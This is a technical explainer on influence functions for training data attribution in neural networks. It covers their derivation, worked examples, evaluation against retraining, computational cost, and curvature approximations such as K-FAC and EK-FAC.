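# Why influence functions are slow and inaccurate for large neural networks, and when early stopping breaks them

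## The leave-one-out effect and its first-order approximation

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. It is a form of training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Engineers use attribution to find mislabelled or poisoned examples and to choose better training data, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) adds compensating data owners to these uses. An influence function is calculated from the slope and curvature of the training loss at the point where training ended. For a small statistical model, the calculation is fast and usually accurate. For a large neural network, the curvature is a matrix too big to store, and training rarely ends at the kind of point the calculation assumes, so the estimate becomes slow and unreliable.

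Statisticians in the 1950s already had the jackknife, which drops each observation in turn and recomputes an estimate from the rest. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, an internal Bell Laboratories memorandum, instead gave one observation "only slightly less weight than the others" and took the limit as the difference shrank to zero. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the same derivative as a tool of robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad observations can move an estimate. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of each data point's contribution to a least-squares fit, and Cook and Weisberg (1982) gave the textbook version in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box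 Predictions via Influence Functions*. They tested the formula on an image classifier with 55,000 examples and 7,840 parameters, whereas Cook and Weisberg had worked in 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

### Loss, gradient, curvature

A network has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. The training data consist of n examples z₁, …, zₙ. For each example a loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the network does on it; for a classifier this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

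R(θ) = (1/n) · (L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ))

The gradient ∇R(θ) lists the p slopes of this average, one for each parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the basic training method, steps the opposite way, from θ to θ − η∇R(θ), where η is the step size, and repeats this for K steps. For large networks, each step uses a small random sample of the examples instead of all n. Training has converged when the gradient is zero, because another step would not change the parameters.

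The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the slope of R changes from place to place. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue σ is the curvature in the corresponding direction. Moving a short distance t from a minimum along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½σt², so the loss rises steeply when σ is large and barely changes when σ is near zero. A negative σ means the loss curves downward, which happens only away from a minimum. When some eigenvalues are zero or negative, practitioners add a positive constant λ, called the damping, to all of them.

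The query q is the test example or model output whose dependence on the training data we want to measure. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise R, and let θ̂₋z be the parameters that minimise the loss on the n − 1 training examples other than z. The leave-one-out effect of z on the parameters is θ̂₋z − θ̂. Its effect on the query is L(q, θ̂₋z) − L(q, θ̂). A positive value means that the network does worse on the query without z.

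Besides the loss, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) allows the measured quantity to be a classification margin or a log probability. It averages the quantity over the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, because two runs on identical data can end with different parameters. Measuring the effect of every example directly takes at least n retrainings, whichever quantity is used.

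### From reweighting to a formula

Removal is all or nothing, and calculus needs a quantity that varies smoothly. The remedy is to give z an additional weight ε and minimise

R(θ) + εL(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original training loss. At ε = −1/n the added term cancels z's share of the average, leaving the sum of the losses on the other examples, divided by n. Dividing by n rather than n − 1 rescales the loss but does not move its minimum. If θ̂(ε) is the minimiser for a given ε, the leave-one-out parameters are θ̂(−1/n).

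At its minimum, the reweighted loss has zero gradient:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Write Δ for the displacement θ̂(ε) − θ̂, and replace each gradient by its straight-line approximation around θ̂. A small displacement changes a gradient by the matching Hessian times that displacement, so with H_z for the Hessian of the loss on z alone,

∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + (H + εH_z)Δ ≈ 0

Two terms now disappear. The leading one, ∇R(θ̂), is zero because θ̂ is a minimum of R. The term εH_zΔ is of order ε², since Δ itself shrinks in proportion to ε, and a first-order approximation discards it. Solving what remains gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), and putting in ε = −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters:

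θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The chain rule carries this over to the query. A small change in the parameters changes the query loss by the query's gradient times that change:

L(q, θ̂₋z) − L(q, θ̂) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Published versions of the formula differ in sign and scale. Koh and Liang report the derivative for a small increase in a training example's weight, so their formula has a minus sign in front and no factor of 1/n. Sindlinger and colleagues use the sign for removing the example. Readers comparing scores across papers have to check which convention each paper uses, because a "positive influence" in one can be a negative influence in another.

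The training gradient ∇L(z, θ̂), one of the three factors, measures how much z contributed to keeping the parameters at θ̂. At the minimum, the n training gradients sum to zero, so removing z leaves the others with a sum of −∇L(z, θ̂). An example with almost no gradient, such as one the model already classifies correctly with near certainty, therefore has almost no influence, while an outlier can have a large influence.

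The inverse Hessian converts the gradient imbalance left by removing a training point into a change in the parameters. It divides the gradient component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's curvature σ, so a component in a direction with σ = 0.01 moves the parameters a thousand times as far as an equal component where σ = 10. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points, whose loss rises little when the parameters move along a flat direction. Damping replaces the divisor σ with σ + λ, which shrinks the movement in flat directions most. The inverse Hessian is also the factor that takes the most computation, since H has p² entries for a model with p parameters.

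The estimated effect on the query is the dot product of the query gradient with this parameter movement. If a_j and b_j are the components of the query gradient and the training gradient along the eigenvector with curvature σ_j, the estimate is 1/n times the sum of a_j b_j / σ_j. An example scores high when its gradient overlaps with the query's, especially in flat directions, where σ_j is small.

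Koh and Liang checked that parts of the influence formula are necessary by removing them in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Removing the factor that reflects each example's training loss made many examples with almost no influence appear influential. Removing the inverse Hessian made every training image with the query's label appear helpful and every image with the other label appear harmful, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many of the harmful images had the same label as the query.

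### Four numbers

The smallest useful example fits a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the loss ½(θ − x)² on each data point x. The gradient of the average loss is θ − 4, so training converges to the mean, θ̂ = 4. The Hessian is 1. At θ̂, the gradient of the loss on the data point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives a shift of (1/4) · 1 · (−6) = −1.5 when that point is removed, from 4 to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

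The gap arises from treating a whole removal as an infinitesimal one, even though the arithmetic is correct and the model had converged to a unique minimum. With extra weight ε on the data point 10, the exact minimum is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). The formula replaces this curve with its tangent at ε = 0 and extends the tangent to ε = −1/4. In the derivation, the error comes from discarding the term εH_zΔ. Removing a data point also removes its curvature, so the loss on the remaining three, still divided by four, has a Hessian of 3/4 rather than 1. Dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives the exact change, −2.

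That correction is a Newton step, a single jump to the minimum of the quadratic that matches the slope and curvature of the loss without the example. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) that the step is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is here. In *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), they propose a version that needs less computation. For logistic regression and similar models, they divide each example's influence by 1 − h, where the leverage h is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that the example itself supplies. In the four-number case, h = 1/4.

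For a mean of n numbers, the formula recovers a fraction (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with 50,000 data points the shortfall would be negligible. The shortfall can stay large when a model has many parameters. In ordinary least-squares regression with p parameters, the leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n. When p is close to n, single examples can supply most of the curvature in some directions. Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted logistic regressions on five classification tasks with images, text and audio, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set. The influence function typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version was close to the result of refitting. Their theoretical analysis of logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs also found the influence function less accurate. When p is well below √n and one example is removed, the typical error scales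 as p/n² for the Newton step and p^(3/2)/n² for the influence function, up to logarithmic factors.

The chain rule adds another error because it treats the query loss as linear in θ. Suppose the query is a new data point with the value 1. Its loss is 4.5 at θ = 4 and 0.5 at θ = 2, so the true change is −4. The formula multiplies the query gradient, 3, by the predicted shift, −1.5, and gives −4.5. The predicted shift is too small, but the linear approximation overstates the drop in loss by more than enough to offset that.

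### What the derivation assumes

The formula has four premises: a unique minimum, exact convergence, a small perturbation and an accurately computed inverse.

Uniqueness matters because the derivation follows one minimum as ε changes, while retraining from a new random start may reach another. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) distinguishes local conditions from global ones. If the gradient at θ̂ is zero and the curvature there is positive in every direction, a minimum near θ̂ persists and moves smoothly under small changes in ε. Only stronger conditions, such as a loss that curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere, guarantee that retraining would find this same minimum. The paper also cautions that the local argument alone does not guarantee accuracy at the finite weight ε = −1/n. Accuracy at that weight is the small-perturbation premise, and the error there accounts for the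 missing half unit in the example above.

The derivation assumes exact convergence when it drops ∇R(θ̂), but that term is not zero in a network that stopped training early. The formula also requires computing the inverse Hessian or approximating it well, and the inverse exists only if no direction has zero curvature.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies the formula's assumptions about the minimum, and the formula works well there. Koh and Liang trained such a model to classify handwritten digits into ten classes, then retrained it without each of the 500 most influential training images for one misclassified query in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Neural networks often violate these assumptions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, note that a network with more parameters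 than examples has many global minima, and that the one it reaches depends on where training began and how it proceeded. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the loss surfaces of networks often have zero or negative curvatures and that training seldom runs to convergence.

### Scoring predictions against retraining

Researchers test an influence function by retraining the model without certain examples and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones, usually by computing a correlation. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the actual and predicted changes divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the paired values lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the actual and predicted changes put the examples in the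 same order.

Neither tests whether the predictions have the right size, as the four numbers show:

| Data point removed | Predicted shift of the mean | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

Every prediction is a quarter too small, but both correlations are exactly 1. More generally, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that any increasing transformation of the predictions leaves rank correlation unchanged. The order is enough for listing suspicious examples to inspect, but not for predicting how much the loss will change.

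Pearson correlation also depends heavily on extreme points and on which examples the researcher removed. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.95 for a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss they had to smooth before the formula would work. They computed it on the 100 most influential training points for one query, not on a random sample.

Most recent work removes many examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced what is now the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). One draws random subsets of the training data, all the same size (such as half the examples), trains a model on each, and records each model's output for a given query. The attribution method predicts the output for a subset by summing its scores for the examples in that subset. Each score represents what including an example adds to the output, so the sign of the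 removal formula is reversed. The LDS for the query is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, and the method's LDS is the average over many queries. Influence functions can be summed in this way because a first-order approximation in the weights is additive.

The four-number case has six subsets of size two. With the fitted mean as the output, the summed scores range from −1.25 for the pair 1 and 2 to +1.25 for the pair 3 and 10, and the true means range from 1.5 to 6.5 in the same order. The LDS is therefore 1, although the formula predicts only half of the actual shift from 4 for each pair. A high LDS is evidence that a method ranks training sets correctly, which is a weaker property than estimating each leave-one-out effect accurately.

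A low LDS can be caused by noise in retraining as well as by the attribution method. Retraining on the same subset with a different random seed changes the output, which pulls the correlation towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) derives the size of this effect for the Pearson version of the score. If the seeds cause v times as much variance as the choice of subset, and outputs are averaged over r retrainings per subset, the measured correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + v/r). For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the paper estimated a median v of 3.43. With five retrainings per subset, a common choice, a perfect method would then score about 0.77 on a typical query. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, on smaller text tasks, v was 0.19 and 0.39, and a perfect method would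 score above 0.95 with the same number of retrainings. LDS values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

The number of subsets also matters, because Spearman correlation computed from a small sample is biased, and averaging over more queries does not remove the bias. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues corrected for this bias well enough that 32 subsets gave the same accuracy as 96 without the correction. Using Pearson instead of Spearman correlation mattered less, changing the score by at most about 0.02 across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of retrainings.

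## What one influence score costs to compute

Each of the two gradients in the influence formula takes only one forward and backward pass through the network. Nearly all the computation for a single score is for the inverse Hessian. But people usually want to search the training set for the examples that most affected a query, which requires a gradient for every training example.

### Building and inverting the Hessian

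The direct method builds the whole Hessian matrix and inverts it. For a model with p parameters and n training examples, Koh and Liang say this takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. The first term comes from computing p² second derivatives for each example, and the second from the inversion. Their digit classifier has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has 61 million entries and fills 246 megabytes at four bytes each. An ordinary computer can invert a matrix of that size.

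ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25.5 million parameters. Its Hessian has about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ entries, or 2.6 petabytes, and inverting it would take on the order of 1.7 × 10²² operations, or about 190 days at 10¹⁵ operations per second. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian takes up 4 exabytes, and inverting it at the same speed would take more than 30,000 years. The Hessian is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but that does not help much at this scale.

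The direct method works well when the Hessian fits in memory, because one factorisation can be reused for every query. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) reports running times for models trained on a million examples from HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions. The one-time setup with the exact Hessian took a median of 271 seconds on a GPU. After that, it took 0.07 seconds to compute how one prediction responds to a small change in each of the million training targets. Getting the same numbers by refitting would take a million runs, or more than eleven days even at one second per run. For a handwritten-digit network with about 41,000 parameters, the same experiments used an iterative solver instead of building the matrix, which would have taken up 13 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

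### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

The influence formula never needs H⁻¹ on its own, only its product with a gradient. Write g for the query gradient ∇L(q, θ̂) and s for the product H⁻¹g. Then s is the vector that solves

Hs = g

An iterative solver repeatedly multiplies its guess for s by H, compares the result with g and corrects the guess. It needs only products of H with vectors, not H itself. Given s, the score of any training example is 1/n times the dot product of s with that example's gradient, so Koh and Liang solve once per query. Applying the inverse to the training gradients instead would give the same scores, because H is symmetric, but would take n solves.

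The product Hv is cheap because it is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. For a small number δ,

Hv ≈ (∇R(θ + δv) − ∇R(θ)) / δ

so two gradients are enough for an approximation. The choice of δ is awkward, however. A large δ makes the straight-line approximation poor, while a small one leaves a tiny difference between two nearly equal vectors, and rounding errors swamp it. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, removed the problem by taking the exact derivative with respect to δ at δ = 0. Each line of the program that computes the gradient gets a companion line, which tracks how the result of that line changes as the parameters move along v.

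We can illustrate the procedure with a model that has two weights, u and w, and the loss ½(uw)². If v = (a, b), then u changes at rate a and w changes at rate b.

| Line in the gradient computation | Companion line |
|---|---|
| m = uw | m′ = aw + ub |
| slope in u = mw | m′w + mb |
| slope in w = mu | m′u + ma |

At u = 1 and w = 2, the gradient is (4, 2). For v = (1, 0), the companion lines give m′ = 2 and Hv = (4, 4), which is the first column of the Hessian. These lines roughly double the length of the program, and would do the same with a billion weights. Each vector has p entries, which take up 102 megabytes for ResNet-50. The network's intermediate values also take memory, as they do for an ordinary gradient.

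In practice, a Hessian-vector product takes a little more than twice as long as a gradient. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) gives five times as long as the typical upper limit. A benchmark from ICLR Blogposts timed both on an Nvidia A100 GPU for the image classifiers ResNet-34 and ViT and the language model BERT. In the JAX library, the product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for ViT and BERT because, according to the benchmark, the PyTorch functions were immature at the time.

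These ratios compare a Hessian-vector product over a batch of examples with a gradient over the same batch. The Hessian of the average loss is the average of the examples' Hessians, so computing Hv exactly requires a pass through all n examples, which takes on the order of np operations. Computing it on a single random example gives an unbiased estimate of Hv in on the order of p operations.

### Conjugate gradients

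Pearlmutter's technique does not directly give the product with the inverse. For that, Pearlmutter suggested the conjugate gradient method, which turns the equation into a minimisation. The quadratic ½sᵀHs − gᵀs has the gradient Hs − g, so when all curvatures are positive its only minimum is the s that solves the equation. The algorithm keeps a current solution s, a residual r = g − Hs that measures the remaining error, and a search direction d. It starts with s = 0 and r = d = g, then repeats these steps:

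1. Compute Hd and the step length α = rᵀr / dᵀHd.
2. Replace s with s + αd.
3. Compute the new residual, r_new = r − αHd.
4. Set β = r_newᵀr_new / rᵀr, replace d with r_new + βd, and replace r with r_new.

The step length moves s to the lowest point along d. β makes each new direction independent of the earlier ones with respect to H, so later steps never undo the progress of earlier ones. When H has curvatures 1 and 0.01 and g = (1, 1), the algorithm reaches the solution, (1, 100), in two steps.

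With p parameters and exact arithmetic, the method reaches the solution in at most p steps. Running all p steps would be pointless for a large network, because p passes through the data take np² operations, as many as building the matrix. Koh and Liang note that far fewer steps often give a good approximation, but each step requires a Hessian-vector product over the entire training set.

Sampling a few examples per step would reduce the computation per step, but the formulas for α and β are valid only if H stays the same throughout. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that conjugate gradients work poorly with the noise from this sampling. Negative curvature is also a problem, because the quadratic then has no minimum. Pearlmutter proposes minimising the squared length of Hs − g instead, but this squares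 the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

### The stochastic Neumann series

Koh and Liang obtained faster results with a method that tolerates sampling. It comes from LiSSA, an optimisation algorithm by Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, and it extends the geometric series to matrices. For a number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

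and for a matrix whose curvatures all lie in that range, the Neumann series is

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

Multiplying the series by g and collecting terms gives a recursion that needs one Hessian-vector product per step:

s₀ = g,  s_j = g + (I − H)s_{j−1}

With a single curvature of 0.5 and g = 1, the recursion gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. The stochastic version replaces H at each step with H_z, the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example z. Because the draws are independent, the average over many runs equals the result of the exact recursion after the same number of steps. Any one run is noisy, so LiSSA averages several.

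For the digit classifier with 55,000 training examples, Koh and Liang used 10 repeats of 5,000 steps. That is 50,000 single-example products, fewer than one step of conjugate gradients needs on the same data. At two to three gradients per product, the whole estimate takes about as much computation as two or three passes of ordinary training. The estimates were accurate, and even one repeat identified the most influential examples, though with more noise.

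Most curvature matrices do not fit the range the series requires, so implementations add a step size α and damping λ:

s_j = s_{j−1} + α(g − (H_z + λI)s_{j−1})

This procedure is stochastic gradient descent on a damped version of the quadratic from the previous section. Each query therefore requires its own training run, with as many unknowns as the network has parameters and a step size that someone has to tune.

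### Why large networks need so many steps

Ignoring damping and noise, J steps from zero recover the fraction 1 − (1 − ασ)ᴶ of the correct component of s in a direction with curvature σ. A larger α speeds this up, but the largest curvature, σ_max, limits how large α can be. Wang and colleagues require α to stay below 1/(σ_max + λ). If α is much larger, the error in the steepest direction grows with every step.

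Suppose the largest curvature is 100, which allows a step size of about 0.01. The recovered fraction then depends on the curvature as follows.

| Curvature | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Recovering 90% of the component at curvature 0.01 would take about 23,000 steps. The number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is very high in large networks. The condition number affects conjugate gradients less, because the standard bound on the number of steps grows with its square root. But squaring the Hessian to handle negative curvature also squares the condition number, which cancels that advantage.

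Ignoring the flat directions can make influence scores less accurate, because the inverse Hessian gives those directions the most weight. Wang and colleagues tracked the solver's progress in directions of different curvature on two small image classifiers. They used the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a substitute for the Hessian that has no negative curvature when the loss is convex in the network's outputs. The solver converged first in the steep directions. The linear datamodeling score kept rising as the solver converged in the flatter ones, and restricting the solution to the steep directions lowered the score. Damping reduces the number of steps by keeping every effective curvature at or above λ, but it also changes the answer in the flat directions. Stopping the series early has much the same effect as more damping.

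According to Wang and colleagues, a good solution can take thousands of steps for each query. They also found that the scores were very sensitive to the step size. They tried six values between 1 and 0.00001, and the best was 1 for a classifier of handwritten digits but 0.1 for a classifier of clothing images with the same architecture, number of training images and damping. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it was 0.01. Sampling adds another difficulty, because one example can have a much larger curvature than the average. Koh and Liang's version of the series assumes that no example's curvature exceeds 1, and they scale the loss down if one does.

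The steps must also restart for each new query because g changes. Wang and colleagues cut the number of steps to a few hundred by reusing EK-FAC, an approximation of the curvature computed once per model.

### A gradient for every training example

Even if the inverse Hessian were exact and took no time to compute, it would still be necessary to search the training set. The solver produces one vector s, and finding the most influential examples means comparing s with all n training gradients. Computing those gradients takes a forward and backward pass for every example, or on the order of np operations in total. *Test of Time* (2025), a study of benchmark contamination that applied influence functions to the language model OLMo2-7B-Instruct, identifies the gradient calculation for each document as the main computational bottleneck. It estimated the Hessian from a sample of only 10,000 documents.

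The training gradients do not depend on the query, so one pass over the training data can score all the queries known in advance, by computing each gradient, taking its dot product with every query's s, and then discarding it. Queries that arrive later need either another pass or stored gradients. *LoRIF* (2026) treats this choice between storage and recomputation as a bottleneck separate from the curvature.

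In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) measured both on the OLMo 2 language models, using a single Nvidia B200 GPU and documents averaging about 500 tokens. Their times include computing each gradient, compressing it by projection and writing it to disk, but not estimating the curvature. The last column scales the measured time up to a million examples.

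| Model | One uncompressed gradient | Time per example | Time for a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.1 GB | 0.056 s | 16 hours |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.0 GB | 0.100 s | 28 hours |
| OLMo 2 13B | 25.4 GB | 0.147 s | 41 hours |
| OLMo 2 32B | 62.4 GB | 0.247 s | 69 hours |

The running times are manageable, and the work divides easily among many GPUs. Storage is the harder problem, because a million uncompressed gradients from the 32B model would fill 62 petabytes, so Heo and colleagues compress them. The full Hessian of ResNet-50 would take about one twenty-fourth of that space.

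The costs therefore recur at different rates:

| Computation | Order of growth | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Building and inverting the exact Hessian | np² + p³ operations, p² memory | Once per model |
| Conjugate gradients | np per step | For every query |
| Stochastic Neumann series | p per sampled example | For every query |
| Training gradients | np | Once if stored, otherwise for every batch of queries |
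| Dot products with the training gradients | np | For every query |

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that the dot products alone take a lot of computation when both the dataset and the model are large. Which method is fastest also depends on the number of queries. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compared EK-FAC with a method that samples parameters near the trained ones and needs no Hessian. The test used 400 training sequences and 18 queries on the Pythia language models, and sampling was about 100 times faster on the largest one. EK-FAC needs a lot of setup computation, and the amount is the same for one query as for thousands, so a test with so few queries puts it at a disadvantage.

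### Compared with retraining

Wang and colleagues trained their digit classifier for 20 passes over 6,144 images, or about 123,000 single-image gradients. Retraining it without each image in turn would take 6,144 such runs, or about 7.5 × 10⁸ gradients. Running the plain Neumann series for 1,000 steps at their batch size of 256 takes 256,000 Hessian-vector products. Each product takes as much computation as two to three gradients, so one query, including the pass over the training gradients, takes the equivalent of about 520,000 to 770,000 gradients. This is roughly 1,000 to 1,500 times less computation than the full set of retrainings, but four to six times as much as training the model once.

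So whether influence functions are slow depends on the question. Retraining once to learn what one particular image contributed would take less compute than this solve, although random variation between runs could hide so small an effect. Once the 6,144 models have been retrained, any later query needs only a forward pass, whereas the solver has to start again. After 1,000 to 1,500 queries, the retrainings would have taken less compute than the repeated solves.

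Retraining a large language model n times is infeasible, so the natural benchmark is the computation needed to search the training set. If the model sees each document once in pretraining, it needs one gradient computation per document. An exhaustive search for the documents that influenced a query repeats all of those computations at the final parameters, so it takes about as much computation as pretraining, even before any work on the inverse Hessian.

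## Cheaper approximations of the curvature and the accuracy they lose

Computing an inverse-Hessian-vector product iteratively can take thousands of steps per query. The main alternative is to replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix that needs to be inverted only once. The best-known replacement is eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which made it possible to compute influence scores for language models with billions of parameters. EK-FAC simplifies the Hessian in several stages, and each stage can change the scores.

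### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

The training loss curves for two reasons: the loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. The Hessian is the sum of a matrix for each:

H = G + R

For a single training example, let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and let H_out be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton Hessian G is the average of JᵀH_outJ over the training examples. The rest of the Hessian, R, multiplies the second derivatives of each output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Squared error and negative log probability are convex in the outputs, so G has no negative curvature with these losses, although R can have curvature of either sign.

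In the earlier model with two weights, the output is m = uw and the loss is ½m². At u = 1 and w = 2, the Hessian has rows (4, 4) and (4, 1), with curvatures of about 6.8 and −1.8. G has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), with curvatures of 5 and 0. Damping raises the zero curvature to a positive value, which makes the matrix invertible. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), whose experiments use this damped matrix, treats the amount of damping as a setting to tune and gives no formula for choosing it in advance.

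In experiments on vision-language models, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) applied conjugate gradients to the raw Hessian, but negative curvature repeatedly made the solver stop early. The ten highest-scoring training examples after 10 iterations had none in common with the ten after 160.

Dropping R does little harm when the network already fits its training data. In the two-weight model, R is proportional to m and vanishes at m = 0, where the loss is lowest. More generally, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Hessians Matter* that R is negligible when the predictions are close to optimal on every example, because the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs are then close to zero. R is also small in very wide networks whose outputs stay almost linear in the parameters during training. A network that stopped training early may meet neither condition.

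For a classifier or language model trained on the negative log probability, G equals the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ when g is the gradient of the loss on a label drawn from the model's own predictions. Ordinary gradients are therefore enough to estimate G. Using the training labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

### Two small matrices per layer

G has as many entries as H, so EK-FAC next treats the layers as independent by setting to zero every entry of G that links parameters in different layers. This leaves one block per layer to invert. The discarded entries measure how similarly two layers' parameters move the outputs. If u and w in the two-weight model are separate layers, the curvatures become 4 and 1 instead of 5 and 0, so the approximation loses the flat direction, in which a rise in u cancels a fall in w. According to Hong and colleagues,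 the theoretical justification for ignoring these links covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer.

A single block can still be enormous. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, or 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. K-FAC, a 2015 method that Martens and Grosse designed to speed up training, makes use of the form of the gradient. If a is the vector of inputs to the layer and δ is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the gradient for the weights is the matrix δaᵀ. The block is then an average of Kronecker products. A Kronecker product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

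average of (aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S

where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of δδᵀ. The two sides are equal if a and δ are statistically independent. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so it is enough to invert two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, which together take up 134 megabytes. To apply the inverse to a gradient arranged as a matrix V, one computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

The independence assumption can badly distort the curvatures. Suppose a layer has one weight and there are two training examples, the first with a² = 1 and δ² = 9, and the second with a² = 9 and δ² = 1. The product a²δ² is 9 for both, so the true curvature is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ², which are both 5, and gets 25. EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but measures the curvature along each one as the mean squared component of the gradients in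 that direction. In this example, it gets 9. EK-FAC takes another pass over the data used to estimate the curvature, and it doesn't correct the eigenvectors, which may point in the wrong directions.

For a fixed number of equally wide layers, Wang and colleagues calculate that finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of p^(3/2) operations and storing the results takes memory proportional to p. For a billion parameters, that is about 3 × 10¹³ operations, compared with 10²⁷ for inverting the full matrix. The setup also needs gradient passes to collect the averages. Each query then takes a few matrix multiplications per layer instead of an iterative solve.

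### Influence scores for a 52-billion-parameter model

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to *Influence functions*, Anthropic's summary of the work, researchers had previously run influence functions on models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. In the paper's experiments, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the traditional estimators and computed the inverse-Hessian-vector product orders of magnitude faster.

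Even with a fast inverse, Grosse and colleagues still had to compute a gradient for every candidate training sequence. They narrowed the candidates with TF-IDF filtering, which keeps sequences that share distinctive words with the query. They also processed queries in batches so that many queries could share each training gradient. In larger models, the influential sequences they found had more abstract connections to the query. But influence fell to nearly zero when they reversed the order of key phrases.

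*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has since run K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four Nvidia H200 GPUs. It compressed a and δ to 64 numbers each, which also shrinks A and S. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the library used about a fifth of the GPU memory of Kronfluence, an earlier library that keeps the factors at full size. That experiment measured speed and memory, not how much accuracy the smaller factors lose.

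### Compressing the gradients

A library can reduce storage without approximating the gradients. The gradient for one layer on a text sequence is the sum of δaᵀ over the sequence's positions, so the library can store the vectors a and δ instead of the gradient matrix and use them to calculate dot products between gradients. For a 512-token sequence and the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the vectors contain 4.2 million numbers and the matrix contains 16.8 million. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, the vectors take up more space than the matrix. Liu and colleagues choose between the two forms for each layer and operation.

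Larger savings require approximation. Random projection compresses each gradient from p numbers to a much smaller number, k, by multiplying it by a k × p random matrix. Dot products between the compressed gradients approximate the original dot products, with an error that shrinks as k grows. The curvature matrix computed from the compressed gradients is only k × k, so an ordinary computer can invert it directly when k is moderate.

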